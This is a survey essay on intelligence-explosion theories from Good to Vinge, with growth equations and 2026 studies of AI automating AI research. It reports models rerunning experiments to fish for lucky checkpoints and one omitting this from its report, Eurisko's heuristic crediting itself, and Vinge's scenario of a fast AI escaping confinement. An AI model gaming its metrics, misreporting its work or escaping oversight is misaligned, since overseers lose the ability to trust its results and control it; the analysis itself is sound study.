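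In a debate with Yudkowsky that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute later collected as a book, the economist Robin Hanson imagined a company called UberTool, which asks investors to fund a set of tools that improve one another. Such loops are common, since people use machine tools to make machine tools and computers to design computers. Hanson argued that they usually run out of improvements quickly, and that no more than three in human history were strong enough to change the growth rate of the world economy. A self-improving machine would have to be an exception to this pattern.

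Yudkowsky answered that the people inside the earlier loops stayed the same. Better chips did not give chip engineers better brains, whereas the loop Good described improves the designer as well as the product. The figures on chip research therefore can't simply be applied to Good's loop, but this doesn't show that the designer will improve faster than the problems get harder.

Another reply is that transistor density kept doubling for decades because the industry kept hiring, and machines could make hiring very cheap. 新智元's *谷歌官宣3万字路线图* (2026), a Chinese news article, describes a Google DeepMind report called *From AGI to ASI*, whose contributors include the company's co-founder Shane Legg. The report defines superintelligence as the ability to do roughly what tens of thousands of experts could do in ten years. It mainly argues that growing computing power would produce superintelligence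 even if no single model exceeded the human level. A thousand copies of such a model, increasing tenfold each year, would number 100 million after five years. They could share what they learned and think perhaps a hundred times as fast as people.

This answers Thorstad's objection by dropping most of Good's mechanism. A workforce of 100 million human-level machines doesn't require any machine to design a better one, although it would have plenty of labour to spare for the attempt. It does require chips and electricity, and doubling the number of copies of a program doesn't double the factories and power stations that supply them. The dispute comes down to something nobody knew in 1965, namely how much extra research each improvement makes possible compared with how much the next one requires.

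### Where the other writers put self-improvement

Vinge took the idea directly from Good, whose argument he quoted in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, an online copy of the 1993 paper. He widened it so that the superhuman designer could be either a machine or a person closely linked to a computer. Without superhuman intelligence of some kind, he expected only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

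In his 1978 essay, Moravec made nearly the same argument as Good, but he started with machines as clever as people. They could work as "programmers and engineers", with the job of improving the software and hardware they ran on. Each generation would be smarter and cheaper than the last. He saw no reason for human ability to be an upper limit.

Solomonoff's Milestone C, a machine that can usefully work on improving itself, comes two milestones before a machine with roughly human problem-solving ability. He therefore expected self-improvement to help produce a human-level machine, whereas Good in 1965 had expected it to begin with a machine already far more capable than humans. Solomonoff knew of one serious attempt, a program called Eurisko that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote around 1980, and he reported that it had failed to improve its own heuristics.

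Heuristics are rules of thumb about what to try next, and Eurisko could apply its heuristics to one another as well as to outside problems. With Lenat's help, it designed fleets that won the American national tournament of a science-fiction war game in 1981 and 1982. Its work on itself was less impressive. Lenat described one new heuristic whose score quickly rose almost to the maximum. He found that it added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever Eurisko made a valuable discovery. Eurisko had run into the problem that Good raised in 1959, because its measure of improvement could rise without any actual improvement.

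Lenat and his colleague John Seely Brown later proposed a reason why the method had worked better on mathematics than on heuristics. Lenat's earlier program AM had found mathematical concepts by making small changes to short pieces of code. A small change to a two-line definition often gives another meaningful definition, but a small change to a page-long heuristic usually gives nonsense. On this account, the method that made the program good at finding concepts did not make it good at improving itself, which is a problem for the assumption that intelligence and design ability rise together.

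Minsky's own writing makes his view clear without the disputed *Life* interview. In a 1966 *Scientific American* article on artificial intelligence, he predicted that a rapid evolutionary process would begin once people had devised programs with "a genuine capacity for self-improvement". Such a program would improve both itself and its model of itself. *The Mind of the Machine*, an essay on organism.earth, quotes his prediction that people would then begin to see everything they associate with words like "consciousness" and "intuition". He gave no date and found it hard to say how close this threshold was, but he thought it unreasonable to expect machines to become nearly as intelligent as we are "and then stop". Like Solomonoff, he expected self-improvement to begin before machines reached human-level intelligence, and his idea of a program that improves its model of itself resembles Good's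 plan to teach the machine its own construction.

Tipler is the only one of the six writers who did not hold that machines would design better machines, so the idea is not common to all of them. He wrote extensively about self-reproducing space probes, which would travel to another star, build copies of themselves from the material they found there and send the copies on. One probe could become billions, but a copy is no better than the original. If people on Earth radioed improved instructions to the probes, people would still be doing the designing. Copying errors might occasionally help, and natural selection could preserve them, but this would be evolution rather than design. The probes therefore don't commit Tipler to self-improvement, and his argument about the far future depends on life spreading through the universe rather than on machines redesigning themselves.

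### What machines had done for AI research by the end of 2026

Good wrote about machines that nobody could build at the time, but researchers can now test parts of his argument. AI companies say they are trying to automate their own research. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* divides that research into more than sixty tasks and rates from 0 to 5 how far current systems automate each one. A system can score highly on many of these tasks and still be unable to carry a project from the first idea to a working result.

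Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested this. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each tried to invent a new technique for post-training, the stage that refines a model after its initial training. Each model had 3,000 hours of graphics processor time and no internet access, and had to beat a strong existing method. The testers compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Human researchers had recently published SDPO in a paper that neither model had seen.

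On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35 per cent of the human technique's gain. But its method slowed training, and it had also repeated nearly identical runs, which gave it more chances to get a good score by luck. When the testers compared methods over equal training times and excluded the gains from reruns, the figure fell to 15 per cent, and most of that seems to have come from copying existing methods. Fable 5 produced no real improvement. It too had repeated its runs, in its own words "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. The reruns appear only in passing in its report and are missing from Sol's.

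Far more capable systems now have the same problem Eurisko had forty years ago. A machine that rewards itself for a lucky run will record an improvement that didn't happen, and if its successor inherits the mistake, the loop produces no real improvement. For now, people have to check each result, which takes up some of the time the machine saves.

Two newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, but neither matched the original. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of the technique without mentioning where it came from. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the technique and gave up after several bad results. Owen and Bye took this to mean that both having ideas and carrying them out are still bottlenecks.

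The test set a high bar because the testers chose a human paper already known to be a success, and most human teams with the same budget would probably have failed to match it too. The test also covered only one technique. But a second group reached a similar conclusion using a different method. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two case studies in which AI agents took on the central question of an unpublished research paper and the paper's authors judged the results. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. They did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both pieces of work.

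Machines do better when the goal is a number that a computer can check. *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, a forum post, describes how TTT-Discover, an AI method, made a piece of code used in protein-structure prediction more than 15 per cent faster than the best human versions. An expert who had helped to set the task said its strategy was similar to that of the best humans, "but executed better". The post contrasts such gains with deeper ones, using as a test case a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. In that contest, a person's original research in 2024 produced Muon, a new training algorithm that cut the time by 21 per cent. The apple-picking image fits Thorstad's objection well. If machines mainly find the easy improvements that people have missed, they will speed up research for a while, but the harder improvements will then require people or better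 machines.

That limit may not last long. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), written for the evaluation group METR, reported in November that the abilities of public models in this area were also getting harder to measure. Owen and Bye noted that recent models score far better than those of a year earlier. AI systems already do useful work on the software that trains and runs their successors, which meets Solomonoff's more modest standard for self-improvement, Milestone C.

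An AI company can also look for the effect in its own rate of progress, as Google DeepMind did in October 2026. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but the company found no significant speed-up. Its internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and investment. The forecasting company FutureSearch (2026) noted that Argon's official documentation lists both of Google DeepMind's warning thresholds for automated AI research as "not reached", and estimated a roughly 30 per cent chance that Google DeepMind would report crossing one by late 2027.

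Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at Google DeepMind, gave a different impression a few weeks later. In an interview that The News International reported in November 2026, he called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the company's recent gains. The difference may be partly one of emphasis, because machines can do much of the work without changing the pace very much. If writing code takes a third of the time needed to develop a model, a machine that writes it instantly makes the whole process only one and a half times as fast. Deciding what to try, running the experiments and working out whether the results are real still take as long as before.

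## How sudden the change would be

Good, Solomonoff, Vinge and Moravec all expected machines to design better machines, but they disagreed about how quickly this would change the world. Vinge thought the upheaval might take days, while Moravec expected it to take decades. They also had different kinds of speed in mind. "Explosion" can mean that progress becomes faster than ever before, that it keeps doubling at regular intervals, or that it reaches infinity on a date one can calculate.

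### Faster, exponential or infinite

When Good wrote of an explosive development, he meant one far faster than any science had yet seen, but he specified no curve. He used "exponentially" for the slower growth he expected first. In 1962 he expected work on artificial intelligence to "expand exponentially during say the next eight years", while people were still doing all of it. The explosion would come later, once a machine could design its successor. He didn't say how long it would last, but he expected medicine to advance greatly every month, so he was probably thinking of years rather than generations.

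Exponential growth never reaches infinity, but it can still be sudden if the doubling time is short. People can adjust to something that doubles every twenty years, but something that doubles every day grows a billionfold in a month.

Conversely, growth that does reach infinity may take centuries. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, solved the equation dx/dt = x^((n+1)/n), with x starting at 1. The answer is

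x = (n/(n − t))ⁿ,

which blows up at t = n. An exponent of 2 corresponds to n = 1, an exponent of 1.1 to n = 10 and an exponent of 1.01 to n = 100. To turn these into years, suppose that x is at first growing fast enough to double every two years. It then reaches infinity in just under three years if the exponent is 2, in 29 years if it is 1.1, and in about 290 years if it is 1.01. In the last case, the curve would look like an ordinary exponential for decades.

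Growth can be faster than any exponential and still not reach infinity in a finite time. Suppose the first doubling takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year, and so on. The first thousand doublings take only about seven and a half years, but the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so no finite time is long enough for all the doublings.

Even sympathetic writers confuse exponential growth with growth that becomes infinite in a finite time. In *Diverse Consequences of Algorithmic Probability*, Özkural (2013) described Solomonoff's infinity point as "exponentially accelerating" progress that continues without limit within a short, finite time, though he added that in practice one could expect only a finite improvement. Solomonoff's equations are not exponential, and exponential growth can't become infinite in a finite time.

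### Solomonoff's equations

Solomonoff reasoned that computing costs were halving every four years because a certain number of people were working on computers. If an equal number of artificial computer scientists joined them, costs should halve every two years.

To make this exact, let c be the size of the computer science community, people and machines together, with the human community counting as 1. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, also 1 at the start. R is the rate of spending on artificial researchers. If R is 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys the equivalent of the whole human community. The spending equation is

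dc/dt = Rx,

so the community grows by whatever the money buys. The progress equation is

d(ln x)/dt = Ac,

so the percentage rate at which computing improves is proportional to the number of researchers. Solomonoff chose A = (ln 2)/4, or about 0.173, because a community of size 1 then doubles x every four years.

To combine the two, rewrite the progress equation as dx/dt = Acx and divide the spending equation by it. This gives dc/dx = R/(Ac), or Ac dc = R dx. Integrating from the starting point, where c and x are both 1, gives A(c² − 1)/2 = R(x − 1). Rx is therefore equal to R + A(c² − 1)/2, and the spending equation becomes

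dc/dt = R + A(c² − 1)/2.

Because of the c² term, the community's growth rate is roughly proportional to the square of its size once c is large, so the community reaches infinite size at a finite date for any positive R.

The square comes from the feedback. Suppose that people go on buying artificial researchers but never let them work on computers. Then c stays at 1 in the progress equation, x doubles every four years as before, and the community grows as c = 1 + (R/A)(2^(t/4) − 1). This is ordinary exponential growth plus a constant, and it is finite on every date. The two cases compare as follows when R is 0.1:

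| Size of the research community | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the human community | 5.3 years | 5.8 years |
| 10 times | 9.8 years | 16.2 years |
| 100 times | 10.9 years | 29.7 years |
| 1,000 times | 11.0 years | 43.0 years |
| Infinite | 11.0 years | Never |

For the first five years, the two curves are almost the same. With feedback, the community reaches a hundred times its original size only six weeks before the infinity point, and a thousand times four days before. Google DeepMind found that its capability index had risen at a steady rate, but this is weak evidence against a later explosion, because an index heading for one could look much the same at this stage.

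Solomonoff gave the time to infinity as 4.62 years for R = 1, 11.11 years for R = 0.1 and 21.51 years for R = 0.01. These figures are slightly too high. When R is more than half of A, the exact time is

T = 2 arctan(√k)/(A√k), where k = 2R/A − 1,

and a logarithm replaces the arctangent when R is smaller. The correct values are 4.52, 11.00 and 21.38 years. Sandberg repeats the uncorrected figures in his survey, so the error is probably Solomonoff's own and not a later copyist's. He may have moved the equation forward in small steps, which makes a steepening curve lag a little. The error makes no difference to his argument.

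The date depends little on money. Spending a hundredth as much (R = 0.01 instead of 1) makes the wait less than five times as long, because most of the growth comes from the machines' own work on computers, and a small budget only delays the point at which that work begins to matter.

### From 1985 to the infinity point

The 2036 forecast comes from an example to which Solomonoff attached dates. He estimated that hardware equivalent to ten thousand brains, enough to match the whole computer science community, would fall in price from $100 billion in 1985 to $100 million in 2025. His equations start in 2025, when spending $10 million a year would buy a tenth of a community per year. R is therefore 0.1, which puts the infinity point 11 years later, in 2036.

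Solomonoff thought growth by a factor of at least 100 was very likely in those 11 years, though he didn't expect it to be infinite. A scientific community 100 times as large might do a century's work in a year. He asked readers to imagine relativity, cars, aeroplanes, quantum mechanics, rockets, nuclear weapons, lasers and computers all arriving in a single year, though any one of them might take a person years to understand.

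Solomonoff also said where he expected the equations to break down. They hold only if computing costs keep falling, and past declines had depended on radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits. He could see enough new technologies coming for "several more orders of magnitude". Beyond that, he wrote, "we only have a faith based on performance of the past".

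His own forecast uses most of that allowance. For the community to grow a hundredfold when R is 0.1, the computing power a dollar buys has to rise about 8,700 times in 11 years. That is thirteen doublings, compared with fewer than three at the old pace. The last few would have to come within weeks of one another, which is too fast for people to design a new kind of chip and build a factory for it. If computing stopped getting cheaper, x would be constant, and the community would grow by the same amount every year.

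In an afterthought to the paper, Solomonoff suggested that he might have underestimated the machines. He had assumed that doubling the computing power would double the research. But human scientists have to share ideas through speech, which is very slow, whereas every part of a large machine could have rapid access to all the others. He thought "two experts in the same head" would be better than two in the same room. If so, a machine could match the whole community with hardware equivalent to far fewer than ten thousand brains.

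Solomonoff's eleven years also start later than his dates suggest. Sandberg points out that the model begins only when machines have reached nearly human ability, because cheap hardware that can't do research adds nothing to c. The best systems of 2026 still failed at open-ended research projects, so it is unclear whether the eleven years have begun.

### Moravec's curves

Moravec (1999) reached almost the same result fourteen years later, without mentioning Solomonoff. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, he used W for the world's knowledge and V for computer speed, and assumed that each new piece of knowledge multiplies the speed, so that V = e^W. If a constant number of people add knowledge at a steady rate, computers improve exponentially, which is Moore's law. If computers produce all the knowledge, in proportion to their speed, then V = −1/t, which becomes infinite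 when t reaches zero. If people and computers both contribute, which he thought most realistic, knowledge grows linearly for a long time, then turns upwards and also becomes infinite.

Moravec suspected that V = e^W was too optimistic. It treats innovations as independent, so that a better sorting method, a better processor design and a better kind of circuit each multiply the effect of the others. In practice, new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete, and searching through more of it takes more computing. He tried weaker assumptions and still got an infinity, even when speed grew only as the square of knowledge. The infinity disappeared when speed was proportional to knowledge.

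In 2003 Moravec found that the boundary between finite and infinite growth was even finer. If x grows at the rate x(1 + ln x), it follows an exponential of an exponential, which becomes enormous but stays finite. Squaring the logarithm, to give x(1 + (ln x)²), is enough to make x reach infinity in a finite time.

Data are unlikely to show which side of such a boundary the world is on. Moravec's 1998 paper plotted how much computing power $1,000 had bought since 1900, under the heading "Faster than Exponential Growth". Sandberg tried fitting the figures to a curve that reaches infinity. He reported in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, which also includes Hanson (1998), that they seemed to be "just superexponential".

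Moravec's 1988 forecast assumed steady exponential growth, but by 1998 he thought growth was speeding up. He estimated that the doubling time had fallen from two years after the war to 18 months in the 1980s and 12 months in the late 1990s. He explained that cheap workstations had replaced drafting boards and automated many of the steps in designing the next computer, a process that resembles Solomonoff's feedback. He saw hints in the curve that doubling times would become even shorter.

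Computer speeds since 1999 give no sign that the pace of improvement kept quickening. High-end desktop computers managed about 1,000 MIPS that year, and a top graphics card for a home computer now performs about 100,000 times as many operations a second. That is nearly seventeen doublings in 27 years, or one every 19 or 20 months. The comparison is rough, because a graphics card is good at a narrower range of work. Computers were doing far more of the design work during this period, and it apparently took all that help to keep progress going at the old rate.

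Moravec's exchange with Hanson also shows that when the cost of computing falls exponentially, even a large increase in spending on computers saves relatively few years. Moravec believed that computing power was the "pacing factor for AI". Hanson asked whether it would then be faster to fire most AI researchers and give their money to the rest for bigger computers. Moravec gave an example in which 1,000 researchers have ordinary machines, the cost of computing halves every year and human-level AI takes 20 years. Firing half of the researchers and doubering the computing power of the rest saves one year. Firing all but ten, and giving each of those ten a supercomputer, saves only about six years, and he doubted that ten people could make all the necessary discoveries in time.

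### A few days or several decades

Vinge expected a much more sudden change than Moravec did. He argued that superhuman minds would create still more intelligent ones "on a still-shorter time scale", basing this on a comparison with evolution. People can solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection because they can try things out in their heads instead of in the world. Machines that did the same at much higher speeds would open an equally large gap between themselves and us.

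Vinge expected the change to be faster than any earlier technical revolution. He thought it might surprise even the researchers responsible, while they were "just tweaking some parameters". He wrote that "a month or two (or a day or two) after that", we would be in the Post-Human era. He also mentioned a story by the novelist Greg Bear in which the major changes take hours.

Vinge's language is less exact than it sounds. He called the change an "exponential runaway", but a process whose steps keep getting shorter grows faster than exponentially, and whether it reaches infinity in a finite time depends on how quickly the steps shorten. He gave no equation. In the same paragraph as "the blink of an eye", he wrote that developments once thought a million years away would probably happen "in the next century", which is a much looser timetable.

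Twelve years later, in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge (2005) distinguished a hard takeoff, which might take less than 100 hours and come without obvious warning, from a soft takeoff, which would take years and might leave people arguing about when it had begun and ended. He counted both as singularities, and he noted that a singularity need not involve anything becoming infinite. He still thought a hard takeoff was plausible and perhaps likely. He found it very difficult to be optimistic about one, because it would resemble a natural disaster and might begin as a side effect of an innocent experiment or at the climax of an arms race. He hoped that improving human minds with computers would at least let researchers keep up with events.

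So far, AI progress has looked more like a soft takeoff. AI systems became capable of expert mathematics and programming over several years, in public, and people are arguing about whether the singularity has begun. This doesn't rule out a very fast final stage, since Solomonoff's curve also rises slowly until near the end.

Vinge listed Moravec's 1999 book *Robot* among the soft takeoffs, which matches the timetable in Moravec's article of the same year. Moravec described four generations of robots. The first, with 5,000 MIPS and roughly the mind of a lizard, would arrive by 2010. Robots comparable to a mouse, at 100,000 MIPS, and a monkey, at 5 million, would follow, and robots with human intellect and 100 million MIPS would arrive by 2040. Each generation would have to do work that people would buy it for, starting with cleaning floors, and the sales would pay for the next. He reckoned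 that this repeated the evolution of human intelligence ten million times faster, though it would still take thirty years.

Moravec's timetable speeds up at the end. He expected robot scientists to have discovered most of the scientific knowledge that exists in 2050. If robots match people only in 2040, scientific knowledge would have to more than double in ten years. That is slow by Vinge's standards, but robots would still go from human ability to far beyond it in years rather than generations, so Moravec also accepted a mild form of suddenness.

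Moravec had reason to think that matching the brain's computing power would not by itself bring a sudden change. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he noted that Virginia Tech had connected 1,100 Macintosh computers, for about six million dollars, into a machine that exceeded 10 trillion operations a second, his 1988 estimate for a whole brain. Nobody had a program that could turn the machine into a mind, and robotics researchers couldn't use it anyway.

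Minsky said much less about speed, too little to show that he expected a sudden change. In 1966 he called the evolution of self-improving programs "rapid" but gave no timescale, and a process can be rapid by the standards of evolution and still take centuries. The only definite timetable attributed to him is the one in the *Life* article, which he disowned.

Tipler's theory contains an infinity at a finite date, at the end of the universe. Sandberg notes that the collapse would take a finite time by a physicist's clock but an infinite time in the experience of anyone inside it, so there would be no "after". This infinity has no bearing on how quickly machines would go from human ability to far beyond it, and the Omega Point theory doesn't require that change to be quick.

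### Which assumptions lead to infinity

Equations can produce any of these futures, depending on what goes into them. The table below sets some of the models in Sandberg's survey side by side:

| Assumption | What grows | Result |
|---|---|---|
| An economy reinvests all its output and its technology stays the same | Output | Exponential growth |
| Machines can replace workers, and their price falls at a fixed rate | Output | Exponential growth, doubling in months |
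| More people have more ideas, and more ideas feed more people | Population and technology | Infinity at a finite date |
| Machines join the researchers who make computing cheaper | The research community | Infinity at a finite date |
| Nature contains a limited number of discoverable facts | Knowledge | Levelling off |
| First-rate findings rise with the logarithm of spending, and spending rises exponentially | First-rate findings | The same number every year |

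In Hanson's model, machines can replace workers, and the change can be sudden even if nothing becomes infinite and technical progress doesn't speed up. People take about twenty years to grow up and train, but a factory can build machine workers as fast as customers order them. Once the machines become cheaper than people, the economy could switch to them within a few years.

Hanson also looked for such switches in the past. He found that world output over two million years fits three exponentials, for hunting, farming and industry, with doubling times of 224,000 years, 909 years and 6.3 years. A curve that reaches infinity at a finite date fitted worse. Each new era began abruptly, and the economy grew at least a hundred times as fast as in the era before. After another jump of that size, the economy would double within weeks. But three eras are very little evidence that a fourth will follow.

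In 2005, Vinge considered a version of the logarithmic case as a way the singularity might fail to happen. If the usefulness of software rises only with the logarithm of hardware power, exponentially better computers would make software more useful only at a steady rate, and future programmers would inherit thousands of years of old code.

Some models avoid infinity only because their makers ruled it out. Sandberg quotes two economists who rejected any equation in which knowledge becomes infinite in finite time, which left exponential growth as the only case that met their conditions. Sandberg objects that a model doesn't have to hold forever. It can describe growth accurately for a long time and fail only close to the point where knowledge would become infinite.

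It can also fail much sooner. Sandberg cites a 1960 paper in *Science* by Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues, one of several studies that fitted human population growth to a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. Its title put doomsday on Friday 13 November 2026, which has now passed without incident. The curve had matched the historical figures well, but population growth began to fall below it around 1970, more than half a century before the predicted date, because people were having fewer children.

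Sandberg concluded that even small increasing returns can produce radical growth, and that growth would probably be extremely rapid if minds became cheap to copy. But he found a "notable lack" of models of how an intelligence explosion would work. Most of the equations represent intelligence as a quantity of labour or computing power, as Solomonoff's do, and leave out what a more intelligent researcher can do that many ordinary ones can't.

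We can still use Solomonoff's model to see how much diminishing returns would matter. He assumed that every doubling of computing power per dollar takes the same amount of research. Suppose instead that each doubling takes a fixed multiple of the research the one before took. If the multiple is less than 2, the equations still reach infinity, but later. If it is exactly 2, growth is exponential, because each doubling eventually doubles the research community, which then has twice as much work to do for the next one. If it is more than 2, growth is slower than exponential.

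Thorstad argued against the intelligence explosion by citing an 18-fold rise in the research needed to double transistor density. That rise was spread over about twenty doublings, so each took only about 15 per cent more research than the last, which is well below the threshold. On Solomonoff's assumptions, returns that diminish this slowly would delay the infinity point but not prevent it.

A more serious weakness is that c adds people and machines together, as if either could do all of the work. Suppose people have to do a tenth of every project at their own pace, and machines do the rest instantly. Research can then never go more than ten times as fast as it does now, however many machines there are. Computing costs that used to halve every four years would halve about every five months, and the growth would be exponential again. If people had to do only a hundredth of the work, costs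 would halve about every two weeks. Good would have called that explosive, but growth would reach infinity only if the human share kept shrinking towards zero.

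## Whether the future beyond the singularity can be known

Growth equations can estimate the size of the research community or the speed of computers at a given date, but not what the researchers will discover or what people will do with the computers. Vinge thought that people living before the singularity could not learn this by any other method either. He was the only one of the six writers to make this ignorance central to his view, which he came to because he tried to write a story and failed.

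### The story that nobody could write

In March 1966 the magazine *Analog* published Vinge's "Bookworm, Run!", about a chimpanzee whose intelligence scientists have amplified with a computer. The natural sequel was a story about the first amplified human. Vinge tried something similar, and his editor, John W. Campbell, rejected it in a letter that began "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." In a later account, quoted in Yudkowsky's article *Vingean uncertainty*, Vinge said he had set out to extrapolate technology straightforwardly and found himself "precipitated over an abyss".

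Campbell meant that authors can't invent thoughts that are beyond them. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* uses the name Vinge's Law for the rule that characters can't be smarter than their author. Novelists can make a character quicker than themselves by spending a week on a reply that the character makes in a second, or by choosing the murderer first and then planting clues for the detective to read at a glance. But these tricks can't supply an idea that the author could never have had.

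Vinge first used the phrase "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. He later explained, in an interview quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, that once machines matched human intelligence the creative impetus would no longer come from us, so what followed would be "in some sense unknowable". In his *Omni* column of January 1983, he predicted that the world would soon "pass far beyond our understanding". He added that novelists who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible.

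Vinge found less drastic solutions in his own novels. In *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), a few people pass the crucial period inside bubbles where time stands still. They come out fifty million years later to an Earth without people and argue about where everyone went. Noahpinion, in *Go read some Vernor Vinge*, describes this as splitting the world up in time, while other novels split it in space. *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992) divides the galaxy into zones that limit how far minds and machines can develop. In *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, More calls the zones a clever way around the problem of writing science fiction in the face of the Singularity. Technology in the "Slow Zone" stops improving after a few hundred years, so the novel can still have ordinary human characters.

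### Fast minds and different minds

By 1993 Vinge thought science-fiction writers in general had run into "an opaque wall across the future". They could once put incomprehensible civilizations millions of years away, but now their most careful extrapolations led to the unknowable within a few decades.

How much people can know about the future beyond the singularity depends on what kind of mind exists there. Vinge used "weak superhumanity" for a mind that is like a human one but runs faster. The engineer Eric Drexler had argued that people could confine superhuman machines and still use their results safely. In reply, Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in a house, with limited access to information, by masters who think a million times more slowly. A year of the prisoner's thinking would take the masters about half a minute. Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner would escape within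 a few years of his own time.

"Strong superhumanity" would be a different kind of mind, as ours is different from a dog's. Vinge imagined running a dog's mind at very high speed and asked: "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" At a million times normal speed, the dog would live those thousand years in about nine hours and still not understand algebra. The example makes a good case that speed can't replace every other mental ability. But it concerns a gap below the human level, and Vinge needed a separate reason to believe a similar gap exists above it.

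A weakly superhuman mind could do only what a person could eventually do. A patient reader could follow a record of its reasoning, though probably long after the mind had escaped. People could therefore lose control to a mind they were able to understand. Only a strongly superhuman mind would have thoughts that people could never understand.

Vinge described strongly superhuman minds in some detail, even though he had said that an opaque wall hid the world after the Singularity. He believed that thinking about such minds gave us our best guesses about that world. He expected them to communicate at many different speeds, some far higher than speech allows, to copy and merge pieces of themselves, and to expand or shrink their self-awareness to suit the problem. He thought our ideas of good and evil would no longer fit, because they assume separate, unchanging minds with slow connections between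 them. He could see only "glimmerings" of an ethics that would fit, such as a possible rule that distinguished self from others by the bandwidth of the connection.

### Two essences and a broken model

In 1993 Vinge named two essences of the Singularity, superhumanity and an intellectual runaway, in answer to different questions. He gave the first in reply to von Neumann's talk of an approaching "essential singularity" in human history, because he thought ordinary progress could not produce one, however fast it went. He gave the second while imagining a future in which hardware becomes very powerful but nothing ever "wakes up", so the Singularity never happens. Elsewhere in the essay he also defined the Singularity as the point where our old models must be discarded.

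Even those models might still hold after superhuman intelligence arrives. Suppose biologists found a treatment that made one generation of children far more intelligent than anyone before them, but nobody could ever improve on the treatment. If the children grew up to take ordinary jobs, many of our models of society might survive.

Vinge later made clear that, of the three, superhumanity mattered most to him. In 1998 he reduced his view to two claims, that superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued for another few years, and that it would lead to forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than earlier ones. He called extremely rapid change "just a plausible side effect". Ten years later, in an interview published in Orban's *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (2024), he said that the fundamental crux was making or becoming things smarter than humans. On this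 account, he expected superhumanity to cause both the runaway and the broken models.

### Minds, models and control

Vinge's claim that the future is unknowable could mean that we can't predict what cleverer minds will do, that our models of society will fail, or that people will lose control of events. He often treated these as one claim, but any of them can be true without the others.

Deep Blue's programmers could not predict its moves, yet society carried on as usual and IBM could switch the machine off. Models of society could also fail without the arrival of minds smarter than ours. If a company could run a thousand copies of an ordinary accountant for a few pennies an hour, economists would have to rethink wages and lawyers would have to rethink employment contracts, even though no copy would be smarter than the original. People can also predict events they can't control, as astronomers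 do when they calculate the dates of eclipses centuries ahead.

Vinge supported each claim differently. He used the locked house to argue about control, and the merging of minds as a reason to expect our models to fail, particularly in ethics. He relied mainly on comparisons with animals to argue that we can't predict cleverer minds.

The comparison with a black hole supports only the claim about models. Vinge said in 1998 that by "singularity" he meant a place where "a smooth simple model fails" and a more complicated description is needed. Newton's laws, for example, fail for objects moving at close to the speed of light, and physicists use Einstein's instead. Likewise, the failure of our present models would not show that nobody could find better ones.

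### What the other five expected

Good's single remark on the subject, in 1965, was that the intelligence explosion would transform society "in an unimaginable way". He probably meant this loosely, because his earlier papers had described possible results, from Utopia to human extinction. He left open whether the machine could be controlled, making its usefulness depend on its docility. Vinge thought Good had missed the most disturbing consequence, and wrote that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

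Solomonoff expected people to be bewildered but also expected machines to help them see ahead. He warned of "future shock", the writer Alvin Toffler's phrase for the distress of too much change in too little time. In his view, people had managed new technologies badly even with years to adjust. His main example was nuclear energy, which had consumed enormous amounts of money and effort for relatively little value. He thought intelligent machines could explain each new technology in terms people understood. If a technology was beyond human understanding, people would be "foolish indeed" to use it, though this assumes they would still have a choice.

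Machines could also "predict the results of social action". Solomonoff listed five limits on prediction:

1. Forecasters don't have the best possible models and can't find better ones.
2. They have only so much computing power, and they already use all of it.
3. Publishing a prediction can change what happens.
4. Quantum mechanics limits prediction, in a way he thought somewhat similar to the third limit.
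5. People can feed the predictor selected data, or bias it in other ways, to get the answer they want.

More capable machines would ease the first two limits but would not remove the third. If a forecaster announces that a bank will fail, depositors may withdraw their money and make it fail. Announcing that the bank would survive might have saved it, so either forecast would have been correct. Solomonoff considered a case with two self-fulfilling predictions, one in which many people are hurt and one in which nobody is. He proposed giving the machine ethical guidelines for choosing between them, or letting a human intermediary decide which to publish.

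Publishing other predictions makes them false, and Solomonoff noted that in such cases there may be no correct prediction to publish. This can happen when the answer has to be yes or no. If everyone avoids a bridge after a forecast of a traffic jam, and everyone uses it after a forecast of clear roads, both forecasts are wrong. A numerical forecast can still be correct if people respond gradually. For example, if a forecast that *f* per cent of drivers will use the bridge causes 80 − 0.6*f* per cent to use it, a forecast of 50 per cent comes true.

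As for the fifth limit, a machine with independent access to information would be harder to mislead, though Solomonoff pointed out that people can accidentally bias an answer by how they ask the question. Despite these limits, he expected much better predictions than ever before.

This doesn't directly contradict Vinge, because people in 1985 might have been unable to foresee 2040 even if people in 2040, with machines to help them, will be able to foresee 2041. But Solomonoff did not address the fact that the machines making the forecasts would also be making the changes. A machine that forecasts a society with thousands of equally capable machines has to work out what they will discover, which may be as hard as making the discoveries itself.

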